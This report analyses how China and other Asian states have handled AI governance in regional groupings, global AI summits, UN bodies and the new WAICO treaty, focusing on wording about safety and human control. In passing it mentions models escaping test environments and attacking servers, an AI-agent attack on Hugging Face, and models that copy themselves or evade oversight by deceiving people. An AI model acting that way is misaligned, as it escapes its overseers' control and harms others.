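Eight weeks earlier, India had joined a leaders' text on AI that included China, so it had no objection in principle to such texts. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, where Li Qiang represented China, the leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of that governance and each state to be free to regulate AI under its own laws. They also asked for protection against excessive collection of data and for ways of paying fairly for its use. These two requests reflect the worries of countries whose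 people supply data to foreign companies, and they concern control over data more than control over AI systems.

In the summit's main declaration, the leaders call AI a "milestone opportunity" for development and write that its governance "should mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", without specifying the risks in that passage. Brazil, the host, had spent the year promoting development and a larger voice for poorer countries, so the emphasis partly reflected its own priorities. It suited China too, because the call for equal access is also a complaint about export controls.

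BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The next year's host is responsible for following up on a declaration, which for 2026 was India. The original five members did write a treaty in 2014 to create the New Development Bank, based in Shanghai. It fixes each founder's capital and votes, and their texts on AI lack that kind of detail.

China also meets the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan without Russia. The six held their first in-person summit in Xi'an in May 2023 and their second in Astana in June 2025. There they signed a treaty of permanent good-neighbourliness, so they can make binding commitments as a group, but this one is a general treaty of friendship.

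The Central Asian governments have pursued their AI plans mostly through larger bodies such as the UN and the SCO. On 25 July 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia, and the SCO's leaders welcomed it five weeks later. They gave weaker support to the projects that would cost money, only noting an initiative for a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, the Tajik capital, and a proposal to draw on Alem.AI, a centre in Kazakhstan. All of these plans are for obtaining AI, while the region's rules on it come from national law. Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026.

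Like the bilateral statements, these SCO and BRICS texts predate Xi's Shanghai speech, and later ones may repeat his phrase on human control.

### APEC before the Shenzhen summit

APEC's members call themselves economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part alongside states. They have never used the forum to make treaties. The third paragraph of the Shenzhen Outlook, from the November 2026 summit, again describes APEC's principles as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building" (APEC, 2026), so the leaders clearly did not intend it to be binding.

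APEC's leaders issued their first text devoted to AI, the AI Initiative for 2026–2030, at their summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, which ended on 1 November 2025. They write that AI has the potential to "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" (APEC, 2025). The Japanese government's provisional translation, APEC's *ＡＰＥＣ人工知能（ＡＩ）イニシアティブ（2026-2030）*, sets out three aims: economic growth through AI innovation and an AI ecosystem that is safe, accessible and trustworthy for everyone; wider participation through cooperation and capacity-building; and investment in infrastructure and energy-efficient technology. Safety is thus a condition for growth, and none of the three aims concerns human control.

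President Trump had left South Korea before the leaders met. The Greek news site Liberal reported at the time that Washington had rejected efforts to regulate AI. Washington still accepted the Initiative, which shows that American officials could tolerate a text with AI in its title and safety among its aims.

In his APEC speech, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, Xi (2025) asked that AI be "beneficial, safe and fair" and proposed the organization that became WAICO. He did not mention human control in that passage, much of which was about literacy and access.

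China hosted APEC in 2026 and held two meetings on AI in Chengdu that July. Digital ministers adopted the Chengdu Statement on the 23rd. According to Yang and Zhang (2026) in the Chinese news service ECNS, the ministers called for wider use of AI in farming, industry, health care, education and transport, and for governments to share best practices to address misuse.

The next day's forum, a lesser meeting, went further on safety. The United States, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brunei sent officials, according to MLex's *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026). Participants issued APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) in the name of the member economies. In the Chinese version, APEC (2026) encourages AI development that puts *anquan* (safety or security) first, and innovation that responds to risks. Participants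 also asked governments to support open-source models whose developers build in strong safeguards. In the same paragraph they praised "market-oriented" policy, a phrase American officials would have welcomed.

Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China, told the forum that he wanted to keep AI "safe and controllable", which is China's own formula. He named the four means in the Chair's Statement from Shanghai that month, from laws to emergency response. UDN's *APEC成都召開AI論壇 呼籲推動安全優先的人工智慧發展* (2026), a Taiwanese report, quotes his speech and summarises the statement that the forum, hosted by China, adopted the same day. The summary includes neither the list nor the word "controllable".

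### What China sought in Shenzhen

China put a proposal to APEC's senior officials at their last meeting before the leaders arrived in Shenzhen. According to APEC's account, relayed by the Egyptian news site El Balad, China wanted a statement on the digital economy and AI in the service of human well-being. The statement would encourage wider use of AI while addressing digital divides and the risks of unsafe development. The account does not mention human control. If it is complete, China was already asking less of APEC than Xi had asked of the world in July.

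The leaders adopted a narrower text. In the title of the version that APEC (2026) published on 20 November, "digital and emerging technologies" replaces "AI", and jobs and prosperity replace "well-being". The text no longer mentions the risks of unsafe development. In the full Chinese text, Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), the term for AI appears only in the name of the 2025 Initiative. *Anquan* ("safety" or "security") appears only once, where the leaders want technology to improve health and safety at work.

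Unlike most of the texts above, the statement has a procedure for follow-up. APEC's working group on human resources will carry out the statement with other groups, and senior officials will cover governments' progress on digital skills and employment services in their annual report on economic and technical cooperation.

The leaders' main text, the Shenzhen Outlook, mentions the subject in two of its 23 paragraphs. In paragraph 12 the leaders encourage governments to deal with the dangers of digital and emerging technologies, and give leaked data, online fraud and "deliberate misuse" by people with harmful aims as examples. In paragraph 13 they "commend" APEC's efforts to advance discussion of these technologies, including the AI Initiative. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, took paragraph 13 to be all that remained of China's hopes for AI regulation, which is a little too harsh given paragraph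 12.

The Chinese version of paragraph 12, in Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), warns about the deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The English says "digital and emerging technologies", leaving readers to infer that Pacific leaders meant AI. The Chinese also turns "human-centric innovation" into innovation centred on "the people" (*renmin*), the Communist Party's usual word for the public it claims to serve. Neither difference creates a duty, but each government can quote the version it prefers at home.

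In both languages the warning covers only deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using AI to clone a voice or break into a bank. It does not obviously cover a model that leaves its test environment and attacks a server on its own, since nobody meant that to happen. Such incidents had troubled Chinese officials all year, and TC260 had written them into its safety framework only two months before the summit.

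UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) reports that, according to Taiwan's delegation, many APEC economies still had objections the night before the leaders' text was due. The main disputes were over concepts and terms, including "AI" and "SI" (presumably short for superintelligence). The drafters could have avoided choosing between the two by using a broader phrase such as "digital and emerging technologies". The delegation warned against treating the dispute as simply one between China and the United States, and added that APEC's members often negotiate until the last minute.

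The text is also the first in some years to be called something like an "Outlook" rather than a "Declaration". UDN cites a Reuters source who attributed the change to China, the host. Xinhua nevertheless reported that the leaders had unanimously adopted a declaration. APEC failed to agree on any leaders' text in 2018, so a host that wanted to avoid a repeat had reason to give way on wording.

On 18 November 2026, business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen issued a "Shenzhen Initiative", which no government negotiated. According to TASS's *APEC economies support use of AI by small businesses*, it calls for AI to be guided by ethical principles and for an assurance that it will "remain controllable and reliable". TASS mistakenly attributes these words to APEC's economies. Xinhua's *APEC CEO Summit 2026 releases Shenzhen initiative* (2026) describes the document as the business community's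 offer to work with governments, and as the first of its kind in the summit's 30 years. Xi's opening remarks, as quoted in Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026), presented AI as a source of growth.

### With and without the United States

Of the four groups, China ended the year with the least from APEC, which includes the United States. The term "controllability" survived in the SCO, which does not. This might suggest that the United States keeps human control out of Asian texts, but that conclusion may be too hasty.

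But the explanation doesn't hold for the other groups. ASEAN and BRICS negotiated with China without any Americans present, yet ASEAN's one sentence is about exchanging good practice, and the BRICS leaders in Rio mentioned risks without naming them. The governments negotiating with China wanted investment, access to technology and a say in the rules. They had little reason to press for a phrase about dangers that so far come mostly from laboratories in California and China. China doesn't seem to have insisted on one either, judging by its proposal to APEC and Xi's speech in Gyeongju.

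The American effect is clearer when two APEC texts are compared. Officials from the United States and China attended the Chengdu forum in July, and its participants produced a text that named AI and encouraged development that puts safety first. Four months later, under the same Chinese chair, APEC's leaders adopted a statement that neither named AI nor mentioned its risks. Washington evidently accepted a reference to safety in a forum text that few people would read. A leaders' statement is harder to agree on because a president has to defend every word of it, and by November the two governments also disagreed over what to call the technology. Because 20 other members also negotiated the statement, it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to Washington.

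In 2027, Singapore will take over as chair of ASEAN for the Year of AI cooperation with China, and Vietnam will host APEC. Both governments already have domestic rules or guidance on AI, and officials in both have shown interest in testing AI systems for risk. Vietnam will also need the United States to agree to its APEC text.

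## What did the global AI summits and the United Nations obtain from China and other Asian states?

China accepted stronger wording on loss of control of AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023 than at any of the three global AI summits since. It did not join the ministers' statement at Seoul in May 2024. It endorsed the texts from Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, but these barely mention loss of control. China has been more active at the United Nations, where it led one General Assembly resolution, co-sponsored an American one, and supported a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. None of these texts requires a government to report on an AI model or to let anyone test it.

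The summits and these UN bodies deal with civilian AI, and the Assembly addresses military AI in separate resolutions. "Signing" a summit text means only that a government let the host add its name. The table leaves out West Asia, where the United Arab Emirates signed all four texts.

| Summit | Text | Asian signatories besides China | Did China sign? | On loss of control or human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
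| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | Names "issues of control" as a source of substantial risk; human oversight is one of many matters to address |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | No | Names models that evade human oversight as a possible severe risk; asks for "meaningful human oversight" |
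| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand | Yes | Calls for safe and trustworthy AI; nothing on loss of control |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Yes | Nothing on either |

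India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the host's text every time, whether it was strong or weak, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they want than China's one refusal.

### Bletchley Park and the second day

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase means that a system might pursue something its makers did not want. The signatories reasoned that nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their behaviour is hard to predict.

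The Bletchley Declaration describes a danger but does not promise to prevent it. The governments resolved only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on such risks, which leaves each of them to decide what is appropriate. They placed more of the burden on developers, who they said have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They also encouraged companies to disclose how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not specify to whom or when.

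China joined the declaration on AI's risks but not the smaller group that Britain convened on the summit's second day to discuss how to test for them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had described that group as like-minded countries. The chair's statement from the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the EU, among them Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists neither China nor any Chinese company.

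### Why China did not sign in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit, which began with the same small group of ten countries and the EU. On 21 May 2024 their leaders issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers to the safety-testing session at Bletchley. China attended the wider meeting of ministers the next day but did not join the ministers' statement.

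China does not seem to have said publicly why it refused to sign the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), so its reasons have to be inferred from the wording. The statement describes the danger more exactly than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers feared models that might copy themselves without permission, or evade human oversight by getting around safeguards or by manipulating and deceiving people. This passage is unlikely to be why China refused, since TC260, a Chinese standards committee, described a similar danger in its first safety framework four months later. The references to human rights do not explain the refusal either, because China had accepted similar ones at Bletchley.

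The practical parts of the Seoul statement were new. Governments recognized their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed on their territory that could pose severe risks. They planned to share testing methods and data through national AI safety institutes, and to set thresholds at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. China had no such institute until February 2025. The countries that had one were mostly American allies, and China would have been joining a testing programme designed without it. China and South Korea, the host, probably disagreed more about who should examine AI models than about whether AI could escape control. India and Indonesia, which are not American allies and had not been in the leaders' group either, signed without apparent difficulty, but neither had a company close to the frontier for outsiders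 to examine.

China's delegation may also have simply lacked the authority to approve a text it had little part in drafting. Within six weeks, China had its own text, the Shanghai Declaration, whose equivalent passages call for testing without naming outside evaluators.

Zhipu AI went further than the Chinese government when it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. The 16 companies that made these commitments promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory, and the South Korean companies Samsung and Naver also joined. FE News reported other signatories from the United States, the Middle East and Europe.

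The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the summit in France the following February, but that summit produced no agreed thresholds.

### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit, France, with India as co-chair, widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and AI for the public good. According to the Indian newspaper The Tribune, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the text had too little on national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance, while Vice President JD Vance used his speech to warn against heavy regulation. China signed, though it had not signed at Seoul, where the United States had. Its signature committed it to little on safety,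 since the governments only commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary promises that companies had made there.

India then obtained signatures from both China and the United States. The AI Impact Summit (2026) published a list of 89 endorsers, 87 of them states, including Russia, Iran and Israel. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), an Indian government page, later gave the total as 91. Malaysia, Pakistan, Thailand and Vietnam are not among the 89, though they may only have been slow to complete the paperwork.

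The short New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". On risk, the governments recognize the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They mostly "take note" of the summit's other products, such as a shared library of testing tools. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week stronger on investment than on binding promises.

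Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of countries rose from 28 to 87, and the summit texts stopped mentioning loss of control, which the Bletchley text had listed as a danger. The additional countries explain some of the change, because poorer countries reasonably put access first, but American policy had also changed. The US government had refused the mild Paris text and was unlikely to accept one on external evaluations, so the Indian hosts would have had to choose between strong words on safety and an American signature.

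### Two resolutions in the General Assembly

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. The US resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, passed on 21 March with more than 120 co-sponsors, and the Chinese resolution, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, passed on 1 July with more than 140.

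The two resolutions overlap a good deal. Both use the "safe, secure and trustworthy" formula, focus on development and exclude military uses. The American resolution starts from how an AI system should behave. It calls on states to refrain from using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and it encourages testing before release and channels for users and outsiders to report faults and incidents. It also promotes human oversight, such as human review of automated decisions, which would help someone whom a program has wrongly refused a loan but has less to do with a model that resists being switched off.

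China's resolution focuses on access to AI. It asks richer countries and international bodies to help poorer countries with equipment, training and expertise, and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". A diplomat could easily read that phrase as an objection to American chip controls, though the resolution does not mention chips. The United States presumably read it that way too, but still co-sponsored the resolution. Because the resolution is not binding, the United States could support it and keep the controls.

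China gained a UN text that it could cite in later negotiations, as it has with Russia and the SCO. The American resolution contains more of what a regulator would need, but the United States under President Trump has shown little interest in promoting it.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the UN's members promised in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly established both by consensus in resolution 79/325.

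In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to the UN release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel is meant to summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report that informs policy without recommending any. It cannot demand information from companies or states.

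The Panel released a preliminary report, written in three months, a week before the first Dialogue. Its main warning, as IISD (2026) summarizes it, was that present safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds a second warning, that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. After an incident involving AI agents, presumably the July attack on Hugging Face, the Panel also issued a short brief that describes possible loss of human control as a concern for collective security, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*. This is the firmest statement on the subject from a UN body, but its authors are independent scientists and no government has to agree with them.

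One of the Chinese members, Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai AI research institute, presented part of the report in Geneva. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he argued that poorer countries lack the means to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards, and that the rise of AI agents is widening the gap. He praised open-source AI and China's training programmes as remedies. This is close to Beijing's official line, but it raises a real safety concern. A health ministry without engineers has to take a foreign supplier's word that a system is safe, and cannot tell whether anyone could stop the system in an emergency. Training would help if it covered testing, but most programmes teach people how to use AI.

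The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the resulting summary, so it has the same weak standing as any chair's statement. It records calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, for protecting children and human rights, and for more cooperation. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET). The first two are AI's promise for development and countries' unequal means to develop and govern it.

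Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped for more. In a statement published by the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, he asked for "meaningful human oversight" and wanted the meeting to spark "AI's San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. Governments' priorities made that unlikely. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organizers collected beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as researchers and civil society, put safety first.

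The speeches in Geneva followed the same division. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), in which three legal scholars review the participants' statements for EJIL: Talk!, found very little in them about any forum that could stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. It judged access to the technology to be the one theme on which governments might make commitments. The delegations were also divided on human rights. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. Japan's statement also left them out, so the omission does not necessarily mean that a country sides with Beijing.

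### Who has to test or report?

The texts of the four summits and the two resolutions contain several requests for testing or openness, all weakly worded. At Bletchley, governments *encouraged* developers to be open about their plans. At Seoul, ministers *recognized* a role in promoting outside evaluation. The American resolution says states should encourage pre-release testing and incident reporting. The Paris and New Delhi texts contain no comparable request. None of the texts names an office to receive reports, so China, Japan and India had no way to report a model under them.

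Some Asian governments have nevertheless acted on the Seoul text. The safety institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore have tested models jointly with others in their international network and published the results, roughly as the ministers had planned. China's institute does not take part, though outsiders can test open Chinese models such as Kimi K3 without Beijing's permission.

The companies' promises at Seoul were easier to check, because they included publishing a framework. Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates each published one. Zhipu was not among the twelve companies with published frameworks that METR, an American research group, listed in 2025.

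Regular reporting on advanced AI in Asia comes from the G7's Hiroshima process. Since 2025 companies have been able to describe how they manage risks in public reports to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies. Japanese companies including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT have done so. Nobody audits these reports, and China does not take part.

The most demanding request so far came in September 2026, outside the summits and UN bodies. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the General Assembly's high-level week. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists its main requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should share reports of serious incidents. UN members should consider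 a new institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders had endorsed the Call when the newspaper reported it, including those of Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* treats Singapore as the only Asian signatory, perhaps because it used an earlier or narrower list. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by writing that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", which is nearly Xi Jinping's phrase. China, the United States, Britain and France did not sign, and Japan, South Korea and India are also missing from the published names. In the wider debate that week, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked that the concerns of poorer countries not lose priority.

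The Call is non-binding, and governments would still have to negotiate every threshold and test. But it ties human control to specific duties, unlike the Chinese and Indian statements from the same months.

### Why China prefers the UN

Chinese leaders have consistently backed UN talks on AI governance for years. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussions there about an international institution to govern AI, and in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos forum that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" at the UN, according to MIRI's collection.

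The UN suits China for several reasons. Every member has a seat at the Dialogue and a vote in the General Assembly, and China works closely at the UN with the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members. At the summits, the host decides who attends each session, and hosts have twice excluded China from the smaller one. The UN's priorities are also closer to China's, since most member governments want access to AI more than limits on it. China can offer them training, open models and infrastructure, while the United States has to defend its export controls.

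There is also a principled case for including more countries. Rules on AI that a dozen rich countries write among themselves would not bind the countries they left out, any of which could produce a dangerous model. People in countries without AI companies would also suffer from an accident, and it is hard to justify giving them no say in preventing one. The Dialogue's organizers made a similar point when they complained that countries with advanced AI sectors had written most of the rules so far.

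Critics object first that the UN is too slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, conceded at a UN event in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker). But she argues that groups of countries can go ahead with safeguards before a worldwide framework exists, as they have done on climate change (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). She was speaking mainly about children, but her argument applies equally to testing frontier models, and it is a reason not to rely on the UN alone.

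A second objection is that the UN has no power over the companies that build the models. The United States, where most of them are, told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. Beijing can put more pressure on its companies, so it could in principle offer the UN something that Washington will not, such as yearly test results for China's largest models, but it has not done so. Civil society groups add that UN forums are less open than they look. A commission that the ITU launched in Geneva in July 2026 includes executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE but nobody from civil society or academia, and critics complained in an open letter.

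The sharpest criticism is that China prefers the UN because it is slow, and so supports a universal process that will agree on nothing specific while avoiding smaller ones that might. Its record fits this fairly well. China did not sign the Seoul text, which pointed towards outside evaluation, but signed the New Delhi text, which did not. Its failure to sign the September Call is harder to justify, because the Call proposes an institution under the UN, which China says it wants. However, China had a reasonable ground for holding back. The United States had not signed either, and few governments would open their leading companies to outside testers while their main rival's stayed closed. China may also have preferred the organization it had just founded in Shanghai.

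The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, according to Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva*. If the Swiss put external evaluation back into the text, China will face much the same choice as it did in Seoul, though it now has its own safety institute.

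## What does the World AI Cooperation Organization commit its members to?

The agreement founding WAICO has the form of a treaty, unlike the joint statements and summit declarations. Governments signed it in Shanghai in July 2026, but each signatory must also consent to be bound before the agreement binds it. By early December, 38 states had signed and at least two, China and Russia, had approved the agreement at home. Official accounts list safety among WAICO's aims, but not human control, and they describe no safety rule that members would have to follow.

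### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make AI development and governance "open, inclusive and equitable". Xi Jinping took up the proposal at the APEC summit in Gyeongju on 1 November. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), he wanted the body to provide "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards.

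Russia supported the idea early. Three days after Xi's speech, TASS reported a communiqué in which the Chinese and Russian heads of government said they were ready to work on it together, and Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026. No government had formally announced before the signing that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Kazakhstan, a founding member, posted the draft on a government website for public comment until 15 July, the day before its deputy prime minister signed the agreement in Shanghai.

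Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July, on the eve of the 2026 conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, among the signatories, but Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* reports that Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister, signed for Russia.

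### Asian members and absentees

The ministry named only a few of the founders, so the table combines several partial lists.

| Position | Asian states |
|---|---|
| Signed on 16 July 2026 | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Signed on 31 July 2026 | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Considering an invitation in September 2026 | Singapore |
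| In none of the lists | India, Japan, Philippines, South Korea, Thailand, Timor-Leste |

Reuters counted 12 Asian founders, so the first row is missing at least one name. Reuters also counted 10 African founders and named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. NEWS.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* adds South Africa and Algeria.

Eight more states signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Togo, Sudan, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. That brings the total to 37. By November China counted 38 founding members, so another state not named in these lists must have signed. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* wrongly includes Iran in the 16 July group, although it also reports that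 the Iranian ambassador signed two weeks later.

Vietnam's signature shows that a government's absence in July did not necessarily mean it had refused. Two days before Vietnam signed, Hao (2026), in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, listed it among the ASEAN states outside WAICO. Hao attributed the split within ASEAN to differences in development needs, regulation and technology partners, and did not think the region was dividing into two camps. Thailand did not sign in July either, although its prime minister came to Shanghai for the conference.

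The largest absentees are India, Japan and South Korea. None seems to have publicly explained its absence, but there are plausible reasons. All three belong to Pax Silica, though that need not prevent them from joining WAICO too. Japan's relations with China had collapsed over Taiwan by the time of the signing. India had stayed out of the SCO's declaration on AI the year before, and Pakistan is a founder of WAICO.

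On 9 September, two members of parliament asked Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, where the government stood on WAICO. Teo said that Singapore had received an invitation and was considering it alongside its other engagements with China and other AI initiatives. She said ASEAN had no position on either WAICO or Pax Silica. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* reports that her criteria were the organization's objectives, areas of common interest, how membership would fit Singapore's existing commitments, and Singapore's overall interests. None of these concerns safety directly, although common interests could include it.

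### What is known about the agreement

Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business news site Klerk.ru. The description below relies on government summaries and news reports, not on the articles of the agreement, so the agreement may cover subjects that those accounts omit.

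| Subject | What the accounts contain |
|---|---|
| Legal form | Independent intergovernmental organization, with headquarters in Shanghai |
| Aims | International cooperation and governance; "beneficial, safe and fair" AI; a smaller technology gap between countries |
| Functions | Closer alignment of technical standards; systems that work together; support for open-source AI |
| Scope | Civilian uses only |
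| Custodian of the treaty | The Chinese government |
| Organs, voting and budget | Nothing |
| Members' duties | Nothing specific |
| Withdrawal | Nothing |
| Entry into force | No number of ratifications |
| Human control | Nothing |

The fullest official sentence on safety comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which says WAICO aims to "ensure the healthy, orderly development" of AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction, for the benefit of all humanity. Xi used the phrase "beneficial, safe and fair" in Gyeongju. His stronger phrase, "always under human control", appears in the Chair's Statement of the conference that opened the day after the signing, but not in the ministry's summary of the treaty. Chinese officials were promoting human control that same week, so the ministry had good reason to mention such a pledge if the treaty contained one. The agreement therefore probably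 has no prominent article on human control, though its preamble may mention it.

Other governments describe the organization as a body for spreading technology. Interfax reports that, according to the Russian government, the organization's aims are to widen cooperation, make AI technologies and services easier to access, and promote "safe, ethical and trusted" solutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an English summary from the RCC, a regional communications body for post-Soviet states, lists the same aims and functions. Klerk.ru also lists joint research and education projects, and help in introducing AI into industry and medicine.

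Kazakhstan's notice on the draft comes closest to describing a safety task. According to *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, on the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz, members would work out common approaches to governance, standards and the safe development of AI "exclusively for civilian purposes". That limit keeps weapons out of WAICO's work, so WAICO could not settle what human control means for an armed drone. The final text may differ slightly from the draft.

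The founders give mostly economic reasons for joining. The Kazakh notice cites access to a forum for sharing good practice, greater capacity and a narrower technology gap. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hoped membership would help promote Russian products abroad. Iran's ambassador spoke of fair access to AI. *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder*, from the Belarusian Ministry of Communications and Informatization, also describes the organization's purpose as uniting countries' efforts to develop AI.

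### Two approvals by December 2026

China was the first to ratify, with a vote by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, on 6 November 2026. The committee's one-sentence decision does not describe the terms. Three days later, according to Xinhua, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would push for WAICO to start operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for poorer countries. He called this part of the "preparation process", so WAICO was probably still mostly a plan.

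Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed an order accepting the agreement. In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification once the state has told the treaty's custodian. Mishustin's order instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify China. The accounts used here report no other state's consent, though a small government could easily have ratified without foreign news agencies noticing.

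It is not clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 in one place as the date the agreement takes effect, and in another as the date the Russian order does. The date more likely refers to the order, because Russian government orders often take effect about a week after publication. If it refers to the agreement, WAICO would have come into existence with perhaps only two members, depending on whether others had also ratified.

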